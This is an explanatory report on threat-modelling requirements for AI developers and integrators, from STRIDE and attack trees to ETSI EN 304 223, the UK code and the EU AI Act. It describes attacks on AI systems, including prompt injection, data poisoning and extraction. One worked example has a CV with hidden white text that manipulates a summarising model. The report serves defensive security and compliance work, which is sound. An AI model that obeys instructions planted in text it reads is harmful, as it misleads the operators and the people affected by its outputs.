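# Threat analysis requirements for developers and integrators of AI systems

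## What threat analysis is and why AI changes it

Threat analysis is a structured way of identifying what could attack or subvert a system, how, and with what effect. Security engineers usually call it threat modelling. Software companies began using it internally in the late 1990s. Standards bodies, legislators and security agencies now ask for it from the developers of AI systems, who create or adapt a model, and from integrators, who build an AI model or system into their own product or a client's.

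Under such a requirement, an organisation follows a procedure, records the result and acts on it. The record is often a threat register: a list of the threats found, the components each one affects, and what the organisation decided about it. Useful entries are specific. In *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft advises teams to record the threat actor, the conditions the attack needs, what the actor does, and the consequences for users and assets (anything worth protecting). A register protects people only if it leads to a change in a system or its operation, and Microsoft considers the work incomplete until the team has created work items for its findings.

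### The four questions

Most current methods are ways of answering four questions. Adam Shostack, a consultant formerly at Microsoft, settled their wording between 2006 and 2014 and explains it in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

To answer "What are we working on?", teams describe the system, usually with a data-flow diagram, which maps the programs, the stores of data, the outside people and services, and the data that passes between them. *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft, gives an invented example. Sales staff send accounting files from their laptops to a server, where a program collects and analyses them and stores the results in a database. A dotted line between the laptops and the server marks a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees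 of trust. The first draft of the diagram mistakenly showed results going into the database but nobody reading them. The customer had not mentioned any readers, so the draft left out a route by which confidential figures could leave the system.

Practitioners differ over how much the diagram should cover. Shostack wants each team to diagram only the part it is changing now, because the wider the diagram gets, the smaller the share of findings the team can act on. Hernan and colleagues point out that threats often appear only when engineers join systems into larger ones, since joining them breaks assumptions each part relied on. For an integrator, the two positions lead to much the same advice, because the part the integrator is working on is the connection between a bought-in model and the company's own mail, files and databases.

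The search for threats starts with the question "What can go wrong?" A brainstorm may be enough for a low-risk system, but it finds only the threats that participants happen to remember. STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, gives the search a structure. The table below illustrates the categories with examples from the sales system and lists typical controls from *Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2017). A control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack.

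| Category | What the attacker does | In the sales system | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claims a false identity | Another company's machine poses as the collection server and gathers the sales files | Multi-factor authentication, digital signatures |
| Tampering | Changes data without authority | An intruder adds a false machine to the list of sales systems | Permissions, digital signatures |
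| Repudiation | Acts, then denies it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and denies having done so | Secure logging and auditing |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data meant for others | A competitor reads the list of sales staff | Encryption, permissions |
| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of a quarter | Filtering, quotas |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights that nobody granted | An attacker makes the collection program run the attacker's own code | Permissions, input validation |

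Analysts apply the list to each element of the diagram. Programs face all six kinds of threat. Data flows and data stores face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while outside parties face spoofing and repudiation. The categories overlap. For example, an attacker who gains extra privileges can go on to tamper with data, as a Microsoft engineer concedes in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE*. Microsoft recommends the list for novices who might otherwise forget a whole kind of threat, but warns that it may miss design flaws that a team would catch by thinking like an attacker. Researchers have since run experiments on how much it misses.

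An attack tree starts with an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe, which an attacker could do by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging a faulty installation beforehand. Any one of these is enough, so the cost of the goal is the cost of its cheapest branch. Some branches require several steps, and their costs add up. An eavesdropper, for example, has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud. A control that makes one attack more expensive raises the cost of the goal only as far as the cost of the next cheapest attack. In Schneier's figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of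 the goal rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

Once the team has listed the threats, it has to rank them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, uses the standard formula, in which risk equals likelihood times impact. If both are scored from 1 to 5, a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1) ranks below an unlikely leak of every customer's records (2 × 5). OWASP cautions against filtering for the most important threats before the search is over, because the team can't rank threats it hasn't found. Likelihood also means something different when there is an adversary. Hernan and colleagues give the example of a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing trouble at random. An engineer might dismiss it, but an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger it.

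"What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers, here with the example of an assistant that can send email on a company's behalf:

- Remove the feature. The company takes away the assistant's ability to send email.
- Reduce the risk with a control. The assistant drafts each message and an employee approves it.
- Transfer the risk. The company buys insurance, or makes the model's supplier liable by contract.
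- Accept the risk. A manager with the authority to do so signs for it.

Controls seldom eliminate a risk, and someone also has to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk. Transferring risk is also limited, because an insurer can repay the company but cannot restore the privacy of customers whose records leaked. Shostack reported in 2017 that 80–90% of the issues his clients found were reasonably straightforward to fix. That figure comes from his consulting practice and is probably too high for today's language models, which it predates.

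Answering "Did we do a good job?" begins with mechanical checks of whether the team has a diagram, found threats, filed them and fixed them. The rest takes judgement, and Hernan and colleagues acknowledged that the field had no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. Shostack suggests looking at results over time, for instance whether penetration tests and incident reports show fewer or milder problems.

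Risk assessment is broader than threat analysis. It also covers accidents, legal exposure, cost and failures without an attacker, and it sets how much risk the organisation is willing to accept. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, needs a built system and can show that a threat is real or that a control fails. Threat analysis can start earlier, while the system is still a sketch and the design is easy to change. The two complement each other, and Microsoft advises teams to base their security tests on the threat model.

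### What a trained model changes

An AI system is still software, and attackers can break into it in the same ways as other software. *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a blog post by Lai and Spring from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), illustrates this with an attacker who wants to change a model's outputs. The attacker can craft a deceptive input, or can break into the underlying system and change the outputs there. Defences against deceptive inputs do little good if the attacker can easily break into the server. Threat analysis for an AI system therefore includes everything in the ordinary procedure for software, and must also cover the peculiarities of trained models.

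A programmer writes down what a conventional program does, but a trained model's behaviour comes from its data, so anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. The training set and the websites, contractors and users that supplied it therefore deserve as much attention on the diagram as source code does. A model may also retain traces of its training examples, which an outsider can sometimes recover with carefully chosen queries. Lai and Spring conclude that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to the data it was trained on. A company that has trained a model on customer records and wants to offer it to the public would find that policy hard to follow.

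Language models also make it harder to keep commands separate from data. Conventional software can do this reliably. For example, a database can receive a query through one channel and a customer's name through another, and it will never execute the name. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any document it has fetched as one stream of text. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will, so a model may follow a command in a stranger's email. This moves the trust boundary in a threat analysis, because once a model has read the stranger's text, the stranger may control what it writes or does next.

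The practical answer is to limit the actions the model can trigger. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and partner agencies, recommends restricting what AI components can do, such as changing files or sending output to external systems, with fail-safes outside the AI where necessary.

AI systems also fail probabilistically. The same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and a small change of wording can alter the result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.01, and an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through. Real attempts are rarely independent, and monitoring may catch someone who tries 300 times. Even so, a filter's 99% block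 rate in testing is a poor reason to close an entry in a threat register.

Repairing an AI system also differs from repairing a conventional program, where a developer can usually find the faulty lines, correct them and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's error arises from the combined effect of a very large number of numerical parameters rather than from particular lines, so developers retrain the model, reword its instructions or filter its inputs and outputs. These measures often reduce the failure rate without removing the cause, and they can change behaviour elsewhere. For this reason, NCSC and CISA advise providers to treat major updates like new versions and test them again. The analyst also has to revisit the threat analysis. Fewer threats can be fixed completely, so more of them lead to a restricted feature or a residual risk that someone must accept.

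### The classes of attack

Researchers study attacks on trained models under the name of adversarial machine learning. Its main classes are these:

- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that the trained model misbehaves.
- In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that makes a trained model give a wrong output, for instance a pattern that hides an object from security-camera software.
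- In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs sensitive training data from a model's outputs.
- In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, which matters when the data covers only patients with one disease.
- In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it.
- In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions that make a language model act against its operator's instructions.
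- In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or web page, and the model follows them.
- In a supply chain attack, an attacker corrupts a model, dataset or software library that others then build into their systems.

Most of these attacks fit STRIDE's categories. Poisoning is tampering, while inversion, membership inference and extraction are information disclosure. The usual controls are less suited to them. Encryption and permissions keep out people who have no right to the data, but someone who extracts a model may be a paying customer who is allowed to query it. The developer then needs other measures, such as limiting the number of queries or giving less detailed answers.

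AI can also be a source of threats. ETSI, a European standards body, defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on the asset. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) applies this definition to AI as both a target and a threat agent. The same threat register can therefore list an AI agent, a system that plans and acts through tools with little step-by-step human direction, as both an asset and a threat agent.

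### Public catalogues

No team can recall every known attack, so analysts check their work against public catalogues. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains one called ATLAS. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the means of achieving them). It also lists mitigations and real cases.

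The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, lists 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and mentions a version 5.4.0 from February 2026. By those counts, the catalogue gained 18 techniques within about two months, so a register should record which version the analysts used. Since version 5.0.0, the data has also included a grade for the evidence behind each technique. For example, "feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. These grades give analysts a firmer basis than intuition for estimating likelihood.

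MITRE's own staff use ATLAS in this way. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The team mapped attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and drew the sequence of steps to look for chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers depend on and where a control should therefore be most effective. By May, MITRE (2026) had also written code that carries out prompt injection against organisational chatbots, and planned to release it so that defenders could rehearse such attacks on their own systems.

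OWASP's lists are shorter and mainly for people who build applications. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for large language model applications puts prompt injection first. It also includes risks from the design around the model, such as excessive agency, where a model has more tools or permissions than its task needs. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate list for agentic applications, with the hijacking of an agent's goals first. A ten-item list suits a small team's first pass, but it is too coarse to serve as a register because one entry may cover dozens of distinct attacks on different components.

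*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a source of vocabulary for analysts. It classifies attacks and mitigations and defines terms for them. The classification covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place. In a presentation on the March 2025 edition, Vassilev lists indirect prompt injection, agents and supply chain attacks among the updated material, along with an index that lets other documents refer to single attacks and mitigations. The index is useful for requirements because a regulator and a developer can point to the same definition of "evasion". The OECD's online catalogue of AI policies still listed the March 2025 edition in May 2026.

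### From Microsoft to the 2023 guidelines

STRIDE dates from 1 April 1999, when *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that all Microsoft product teams use it during design. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. Kohnfelder and Garg already thought it reasonable to accept many denial-of-service threats without addressing them, provided that the team identified each one and documented its reasons.

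Microsoft soon made the practice compulsory internally. It did not consider a product's design complete without a threat model, according to a CODE Magazine article in which a co-author of the handbook *Writing Secure Code* looked back on the company's Windows security push of early 2002. By 2008, threat modelling was part of the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of processes for every Microsoft product with significant security or privacy risks (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*).

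The guidelines from NCSC and CISA extended threat analysis to AI. Agencies from 18 countries signed them, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) published its version on 27 November 2023. Under the guidelines, providers should assess threats as part of risk management, consider what would happen to users, organisations and wider society if an AI component failed or was compromised, and document their decisions. They should then take the threat model into account when choosing an AI model, including whether to train one, adapt an existing one or use one over the internet. Providers should also expect some threats to grow as AI systems become more valuable targets and AI enables new automated attacks.

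The word "provider" covers both companies that train their own models and companies that build on someone else's, though later standards distinguish between the two more precisely. NCSC and CISA place responsibility on providers because users further down the supply chain rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks. Where a provider cannot mitigate a risk, it should tell those users what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely. A company using the component can then add the residual risk to its own register, provided that the supplier has recorded it and passed it on. The guidelines are advisory. They prescribe no method, refer readers to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for more detail, and leave each provider to judge whether its analysis is good enough.

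## The ETSI baseline standard and the UK code: who must analyse what

The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA were advice. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European Standard, has since turned much of that advice into numbered requirements. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life cycle from design to disposal. Principle 3 deals with threat analysis, and two provisions of Principle 2 extend this analysis to components from outside suppliers and to the permissions an AI system holds on other systems.

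### From a British code to a European Standard

The text began as a UK government proposal. The *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed a voluntary code based on the 2023 guidelines. The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024, and DSIT published the revised text as the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025.

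Respondents had asked for more help in applying the code. DSIT commissioned a guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, according to its web page accompanying the code, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on a rented language model, a software firm that runs a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that releases a model openly.

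DSIT had planned from the start to take the code to a standards body. It chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the first version in April 2025 as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223. In May it published a companion guide, the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), TR 104 128. In December it adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The wording of Principle 3 is almost identical in the UK code and the European Standard.

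None of the three versions binds a company by itself, but they differ in status. The UK code is voluntary, and its "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it. A Technical Specification is also voluntary, and no country has to adopt it. National standards bodies must publish a European Standard as a national standard and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. For EN 304 223, the deadline for both was 30 September 2026. Estonia's standards body, EVS, has had the standard in force since 31 December 2025 and lists no directive or regulation connected with it. A company is therefore bound mainly by contract, for example when a customer makes conformity a condition of purchase. The EU's AI Act does bind companies, and a separate cybersecurity standard for it is in draft.

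ETSI's April Technical Specification listed OWASP's material, MITRE ATLAS's mitigations and NIST's classification of attacks as normative references, meaning documents necessary for applying it. The December European Standard lists them as informative, and ETSI states that conformance does not require them.

### Who counts as a developer or an operator

ETSI defines a developer as any business, organisation or individual responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system. A system operator is a business or organisation responsible for embedding or deploying a model and system in its infrastructure, or for maintaining it afterwards. The term includes contractors who do this for clients, so it covers most integrators. An organisation that fills both roles has both sets of duties.

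In DSIT's examples, an organisation that only uses AI components from other companies is likely to be a system operator, while a software vendor that creates AI in-house and runs it in its own infrastructure is likely to be both a developer and a system operator. DSIT also says that a reseller that sells models but neither develops nor deploys them probably falls outside the code, as do academics whose systems are never used outside the laboratory.

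The word "adapting" was added to the definition after the consultation, to reflect how people use open-source models. The definition therefore covers Sotiropoulos's fraud-detection firm, which takes an openly available model, trains it further on other data and hosts the result. A company that builds a customer chatbot around a rented, unmodified model is harder to classify. It has created an AI system, which makes it a developer under ETSI's definition, but it also resembles DSIT's example of an organisation that only uses other companies' components. The classification matters because some duties apply only to developers. Such a company would do best to assume that it has both roles, since its supplier cannot analyse a chatbot it has never seen.

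ETSI defines three further groups. Data custodians control data permissions and integrity, end-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that the system may affect even though they don't use it. Principle 3 places its duties on developers and operators, who must warn end-users of some threats, but nobody has to warn affected entities. A job applicant may therefore never learn of a known weakness in the AI tool an employer uses to process their CV.

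### The verbs in Principle 3

In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The table lists the provisions of Principle 3 on that basis. The UK code has the same provisions under the shorter numbers 3.1 to 3.4.

| Provision | Who acts | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1 | Developers and operators | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Review the threat model regularly and address AI-specific attacks |
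| 5.1.3-1.1 | Developers and operators | Cover the risks of each new or changed setting | |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developers | Manage the risks of functions the system does not need | |
| 5.1.3-1.3 | Operators | Apply controls, weighing cost and risk tolerance | |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then operators | Pass on threats the developer cannot resolve | Describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do |
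| 5.1.3-3 | Operators | | Obtain assurance from outside parties responsible for a risk |
| 5.1.3-4 | Developers and operators | | Monitor and review the infrastructure continuously |

The biggest gap is in the first row. ETSI requires an organisation to analyse threats but only recommends that the analysis cover attacks specific to AI. A team could meet the requirement in 5.1.3-1 by applying STRIDE to its servers and databases, without ever considering where its training data came from.

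ETSI names three AI-specific attacks there: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. All three concern training data. The list omits prompt injection, although ETSI's introduction gives indirect prompt injection as one reason why AI needs separate treatment. The words "such as" mark the three attacks as examples, but a hurried team may well copy them into a template and stop. That would be a poor choice for the company with a chatbot on a rented model. It has no access to the training data and can do little about poisoning there, whereas anyone who can type into the chatbot, or supply a document for it to read, can attempt prompt injection.

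Other parts of the standard narrow the gap. Under 5.1.2-1, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the associated AI security risks and how it will mitigate them. Under 5.1.2-2, developers and operators have to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Prompt injection fits that definition. A company would find it hard to show that its chatbot withstands an attack it has never analysed, so the standard as a whole implies a stronger duty than Principle 3 contains, though anyone who reads only the section on threats will miss it.

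Sotiropoulos is more specific about what the analysis should cover. He advises teams to record the likelihood and severity of each threat and to list mitigations from OWASP or MITRE. The chatbot team should map its data flows and look for conventional attacks and attacks on language models. The fraud-detection firm should check its training environment for poisoning, model tampering and serialisation attacks, in which a saved model file contains malicious code that runs when someone loads it. It should check the running service for evasion, extraction, inversion and membership inference.

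### When to repeat the analysis

ETSI defines threat modelling as a process for identifying and addressing threats to a system "during its design and development phases". But provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires organisations to carry it out for risks that arise when they add or update a setting at any stage of the life cycle. The two statements conflict for a system already in use. The provision should prevail, because it is a specific requirement and the definition only explains a term. An operator that relied on the definition would stop analysing threats at about the time attackers could first reach the system.

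Small changes can have security consequences, as Sotiropoulos's examples show. If the chatbot's owner adds a feedback form, the form becomes a new way to send hostile text into the system. If the fraud-detection firm changes the threshold for treating a transaction as suspicious, criminals may find it easier to stay just below it. If the organisation with the open model accepts plug-ins from its community, it has to consider malicious code.

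Read literally, the provision covers every setting, including trivial ones. A team could keep a short list of changes that need a full analysis and have an engineer check the rest in a few minutes. A more serious problem is that a new attack can make an old analysis obsolete without anyone changing a setting, and ETSI only recommends regular reviews and continuous monitoring to address this. Sotiropoulos interprets "regularly" according to risk, from continuous or weekly checks for high-risk systems to quarterly or annual checks for low-risk ones.

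DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says that the department strengthened the provision on continuous monitoring from "should" to "shall" because of the feedback. However, the code DSIT published at the same time uses "should", as does the European Standard. Anyone who read only the government's response would wrongly believe that continuous monitoring was a requirement.

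A supplier's updates can also leave a threat analysis out of date. Under 5.4.1-2, the 2023 advice to retest after a major update remains only a "should" for developers. If a chatbot's owner lets the supplier replace the model automatically, the owner changes no setting when this happens, and the existing threat analysis then describes a model the chatbot no longer uses. An operator can avoid this by fixing the model version in its configuration, so that each upgrade is a deliberate change that triggers the analysis under 5.1.3-1.1.

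### Functions nobody uses

Many current models accept images and sound as well as text. If a company buys one for a text-only service, the image input may still work. ETSI uses this case to illustrate provision 5.1.3-1.2, which requires developers to manage the risks of superfluous functions. An attacker could send a picture with instructions written in it, and a filter that examines only typed text would miss them.

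Sotiropoulos asks teams to include such inputs in the threat analysis and then restrict them. The chatbot team can block images and speech before they reach the model. The company that sells access to a large model can offer a separate text-only connection, or a fixed set of voices in place of voice cloning. Removing the function usually takes less work than defending it, and the team no longer has to keep up with new attacks on images.

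The duty falls on developers alone. An operator that buys a finished product with an unused image input has only the general duty to analyse threats, and it may not know that the input exists. It should ask the supplier which inputs the product accepts, including any that the user interface does not show.

### Choosing controls by cost

Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but under 5.1.3-1.3 they may weigh the cost and their own risk tolerance. Some freedom is unavoidable because a standard that covers hospitals, local councils and online shops cannot prescribe one set of controls for all of them.

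Sotiropoulos recommends setting priorities by aligning the usual score for likelihood and impact with the organisation's risk tolerance. The same threat can then get different scores in different uses. He rates indirect prompt injection as high when a chatbot helps with recruitment, and as low when it summarises internal documents. The low rating holds only if outsiders cannot get text into those documents. Many companies' internal files include customers' emails and suppliers' invoices, so the threat should be scored higher for an assistant that reads them.

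The provision's weak point is that the operator judges risk by its own tolerance, while other people may bear the harm. A recruitment agency may accept a small chance that its software misjudges an applicant, because the applicant loses the job and the agency loses very little. ETSI does not require the agency to count the applicant's loss, so an agency that wants an honest score has to include it in the impact column itself.

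### Passing on a threat that the developer cannot resolve

Provision 5.1.3-2 makes the 2023 advice to tell users about unmitigated risks a requirement. The developer must tell the system operator about these risks, because the operator needs this information to analyse its own system, and the operator must then tell the end-users.

Sotiropoulos gives the example of a chatbot that summarises documents and may be open to indirect prompt injection. He suggests telling operators about this risk so that they can add measures such as checks on PDF files and human review. If a recruitment agency bought a similar tool to summarise CVs, the hand-over would work as follows.

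1. The developer's analysis finds that an applicant can hide instructions in a CV, for instance in white letters on a white background, and that the model sometimes follows them. The developer adds training and filters. Fewer attacks succeed, but some still do, so the threat remains unresolved.
2. The developer writes to the agency. It describes the attack, explains that a summary may praise an unsuitable applicant or omit a fact, and recommends checking files before the model reads them.
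3. The agency enters the threat in its own register. It had planned to let the tool rank applicants and send rejections by email, so a manipulated summary could have cost other applicants an interview without anyone noticing. It scores the threat as high.
4. The agency changes its design. A separate program now extracts only the text that a human reader would see, and passes that to the model. The tool can no longer send email, and a recruiter compares the summary with the CV before rejecting anyone.
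5. The agency tells its recruiters, who are the end-users, why they have to read the original CV and what a manipulated summary might look like.

Some risk remains, because an applicant can still write a manipulative sentence in visible text, and a recruiter with 200 CVs may skip the comparison. A manager has to accept that risk or pay for more reviewers. The developer could not have made these decisions, because it did not know that the agency planned to send automatic rejections.

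The hand-over works differently for the fraud detector. The developer cannot rule out evasion by criminals who make a transaction look ordinary. Sotiropoulos has the developer notify the operator, which then builds real-time monitoring for suspicious patterns in the inputs. Only the operator can do this, because the developer does not see the live transactions.

ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats that cannot be resolved, but only recommends that the notice include details of the risk, its possible impact and the suggested response. A developer could meet the requirement with one sentence saying its product "may be vulnerable to prompt injection", which would tell the agency almost nothing about hidden text in PDFs. ETSI also sets no deadline and does not define when a threat "cannot be resolved". A developer that could fix a weakness at great expense might pass it on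 instead, or might call it resolved after adding a filter that stops most attacks. An operator can protect itself by specifying the contents and timing of these notices in the purchase contract.

### Components and permissions

Operators rarely build everything themselves, so part of the threat analysis concerns other companies' work. Under 5.1.2-4, a developer or operator that uses an external component must carry out due diligence and a risk assessment that covers AI-specific risks. Because ETSI requires this coverage, a company has a firmer duty to consider AI-specific risks in a model it buys than it has under 5.1.3-1 for a model it trains.

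Sotiropoulos suggests checking a component's origin, version, licence and known weaknesses, and using checksums to confirm that nobody has altered it. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the supplier released, so a model poisoned before release would still pass the check. The chatbot team should also read the supplier's documentation and published test results, or run its own tests. The fraud-detection firm needs to scan its base model for serialisation attacks, store approved models in an internal repository and allow only those models in the live service.

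An operator may use a poorly documented component under 5.2.3-2, but has to justify the choice in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. It also has to assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the justification with end-users. Developers and operators have to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so they cannot rely entirely on a supplier's own results.

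Checks on the supplier are weaker. Provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence on an external provider, but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard. Sotiropoulos proposes asking cloud and model providers for evidence, and lets a small organisation use a simple self-assessment checklist. A small firm has little power to demand more from a large model company, and a completed checklist mainly records what the supplier is willing to claim.

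Under 5.1.2-6, developers and operators must grant an AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources only the permissions its function requires, and must assess the risk of those permissions. Sotiropoulos recommends assessing every state the model could get into, including ones the designers never intended. For a chatbot connected to a booking system, the team should ask what would happen if the model used its connections in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. The team can also give a security specialist the full list of permissions and ask how much damage they could do with them. This exercise doesn't require predicting the model's behaviour, so it remains useful even when the team has missed a particular attack.

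### Support, cost and calls for compulsion

The consultation drew 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 106 who answered the question on Principle 3, 84% wanted the principle in the code and 9% did not, according to DSIT. The draft called the principle "Model the threats to your system". DSIT changed the title to include managing risks, and expanded 3.1 to explain what threat modelling could involve.

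Respondents were more evenly divided on whether the code gave developers and operators enough detail. Of 107 respondents, 45% agreed that it did, 32% disagreed and 23% did not know. DSIT described this as a majority in favour of the existing level of detail, although 45% is less than half. The department decided against adding sub-provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive, and put the detail in Sotiropoulos's guide instead.

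As a result, no version of the text prescribes a method. Sotiropoulos mentions templates based on STRIDE or on PASTA, a seven-stage method that starts from business objectives and simulates attacks, but stresses that organisations may use other solutions. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that covers both fraud detectors and chatbots. It also means that an organisation that spent an afternoon with a list can report that it has analysed its threats, just as one that spent a month on diagrams and tests can.

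Cost was the other main concern. Of 65 organisations that answered, 62% expected financial or other effects from implementing the code, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. Very few supplied figures. DSIT, which also gave no figures, replied that it believed the costs of good security were smaller than the impact of a successful attack. That comparison is not much help to a small company, which has to pay for the analysis now and may never suffer such an attack. Respondents also worried about finding people with the right skills. A DSIT study found a significant number of firms in the UK market offering services relevant to the code, but these may still be too expensive for a small charity.

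The guide recommends that larger companies require a completed threat model before approving deployment. It exempts small organisations from this approval step and suggests reusable templates and free diagram tools instead. A small developer of an open language model should still perform the same type of threat modelling as a large commercial provider.

Open-source developers also have trouble telling integrators about threats. Unlike a commercial supplier with a list of customers, someone who publishes a model for free download usually does not know who has built it into a product, and so cannot contact them. DSIT and ETSI acknowledge that some provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models. Sotiropoulos proposes that these developers document the risks and recommended safeguards for the model's users. This leaves integrators to find the documentation and check it again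 when the developer revises it.

Some respondents wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT declined, pointing to the 80% of 116 respondents who supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. But the respondents were self-selected, and many were organisations that would have to bear the cost of compulsory rules. Their support doesn't show whether a voluntary code will change the behaviour of companies that ignored the consultation.

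### Who checks the analysis

An outsider checking conformity with Principle 3 would have little to measure, because ETSI does not specify what the analysis must contain at a minimum, how often it must be repeated or how to judge whether it is adequate. Sotiropoulos left conformity checks out of his guide because standards bodies write separate specifications for them.

HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security controls, words its requirements for AI systems so that an assessor can test them. An organisation has to keep a threat register and repeat the analysis every six months. The assessor can compare the register with the system's components and check the dates. Under ETSI's wording, the organisation could answer that it reviews its threats "regularly", and the assessor would have to argue about what that means. A team can update its HITRUST register on time and still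 miss the most important threat, but a missing register or an eight-month gap between analyses is a clear failure that a customer or an insurer can act on.

ETSI's answer is TS 104 216, a separate document on conformance assessment, which it describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. The document was still in development in January 2026, when techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported that the UK government would also update its code to match the European Standard. Conformance assessment can give customers a common basis for asking what evidence supports a supplier's claim, but it cannot add duties that the standard lacks. An assessor who applies EN 304 223 as written has no fixed interval to enforce and little basis for objecting when an operator omits an expensive control, as long as the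 decision fits the operator's own risk tolerance.

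## The EU AI Act and its draft cybersecurity standard

The EU's AI Act is legally binding, unlike EN 304 223, which a company can ignore unless a customer insists on it. Article 15 of the Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and a provider that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, education, migration and biometric identification, as well as AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The Act's text on cybersecurity is only a few sentences long, and standards bodies are writing the detail in a draft standard, prEN 18282.

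### What Article 15(5) requires

Under Article 15(5), a high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Security measures have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must also prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five groups of attack:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training, such as a downloaded model
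- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks, which include model inversion, membership inference and model extraction
- model flaws, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit rather than attacks in themselves.

A provider can hardly comply with the article without doing a threat analysis, although the text uses neither that term nor "threat modelling", because it must identify the risks before it can show that its measures suit them. The words "where appropriate" allow a provider to leave out a defence against, for example, model inversion, but only if it can explain why that attack doesn't matter for its system. In *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the Commission's original proposal, Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) likewise argued that compliance requires a security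 risk assessment of the whole system. They also warned that some models cannot yet be secured on their own, so other parts of the system have to compensate.

Other articles require the provider to continue the analysis over time and document it. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The technical documentation must describe the cybersecurity measures, and an authority can ask to see it.

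### When an integrator becomes a provider

Article 15 applies to the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses someone else's system in its work is a deployer. Deployers must follow the instructions for use and monitor the system, but Article 15 does not require them to analyse threats. ETSI, by contrast, expects both operators and developers to do so.

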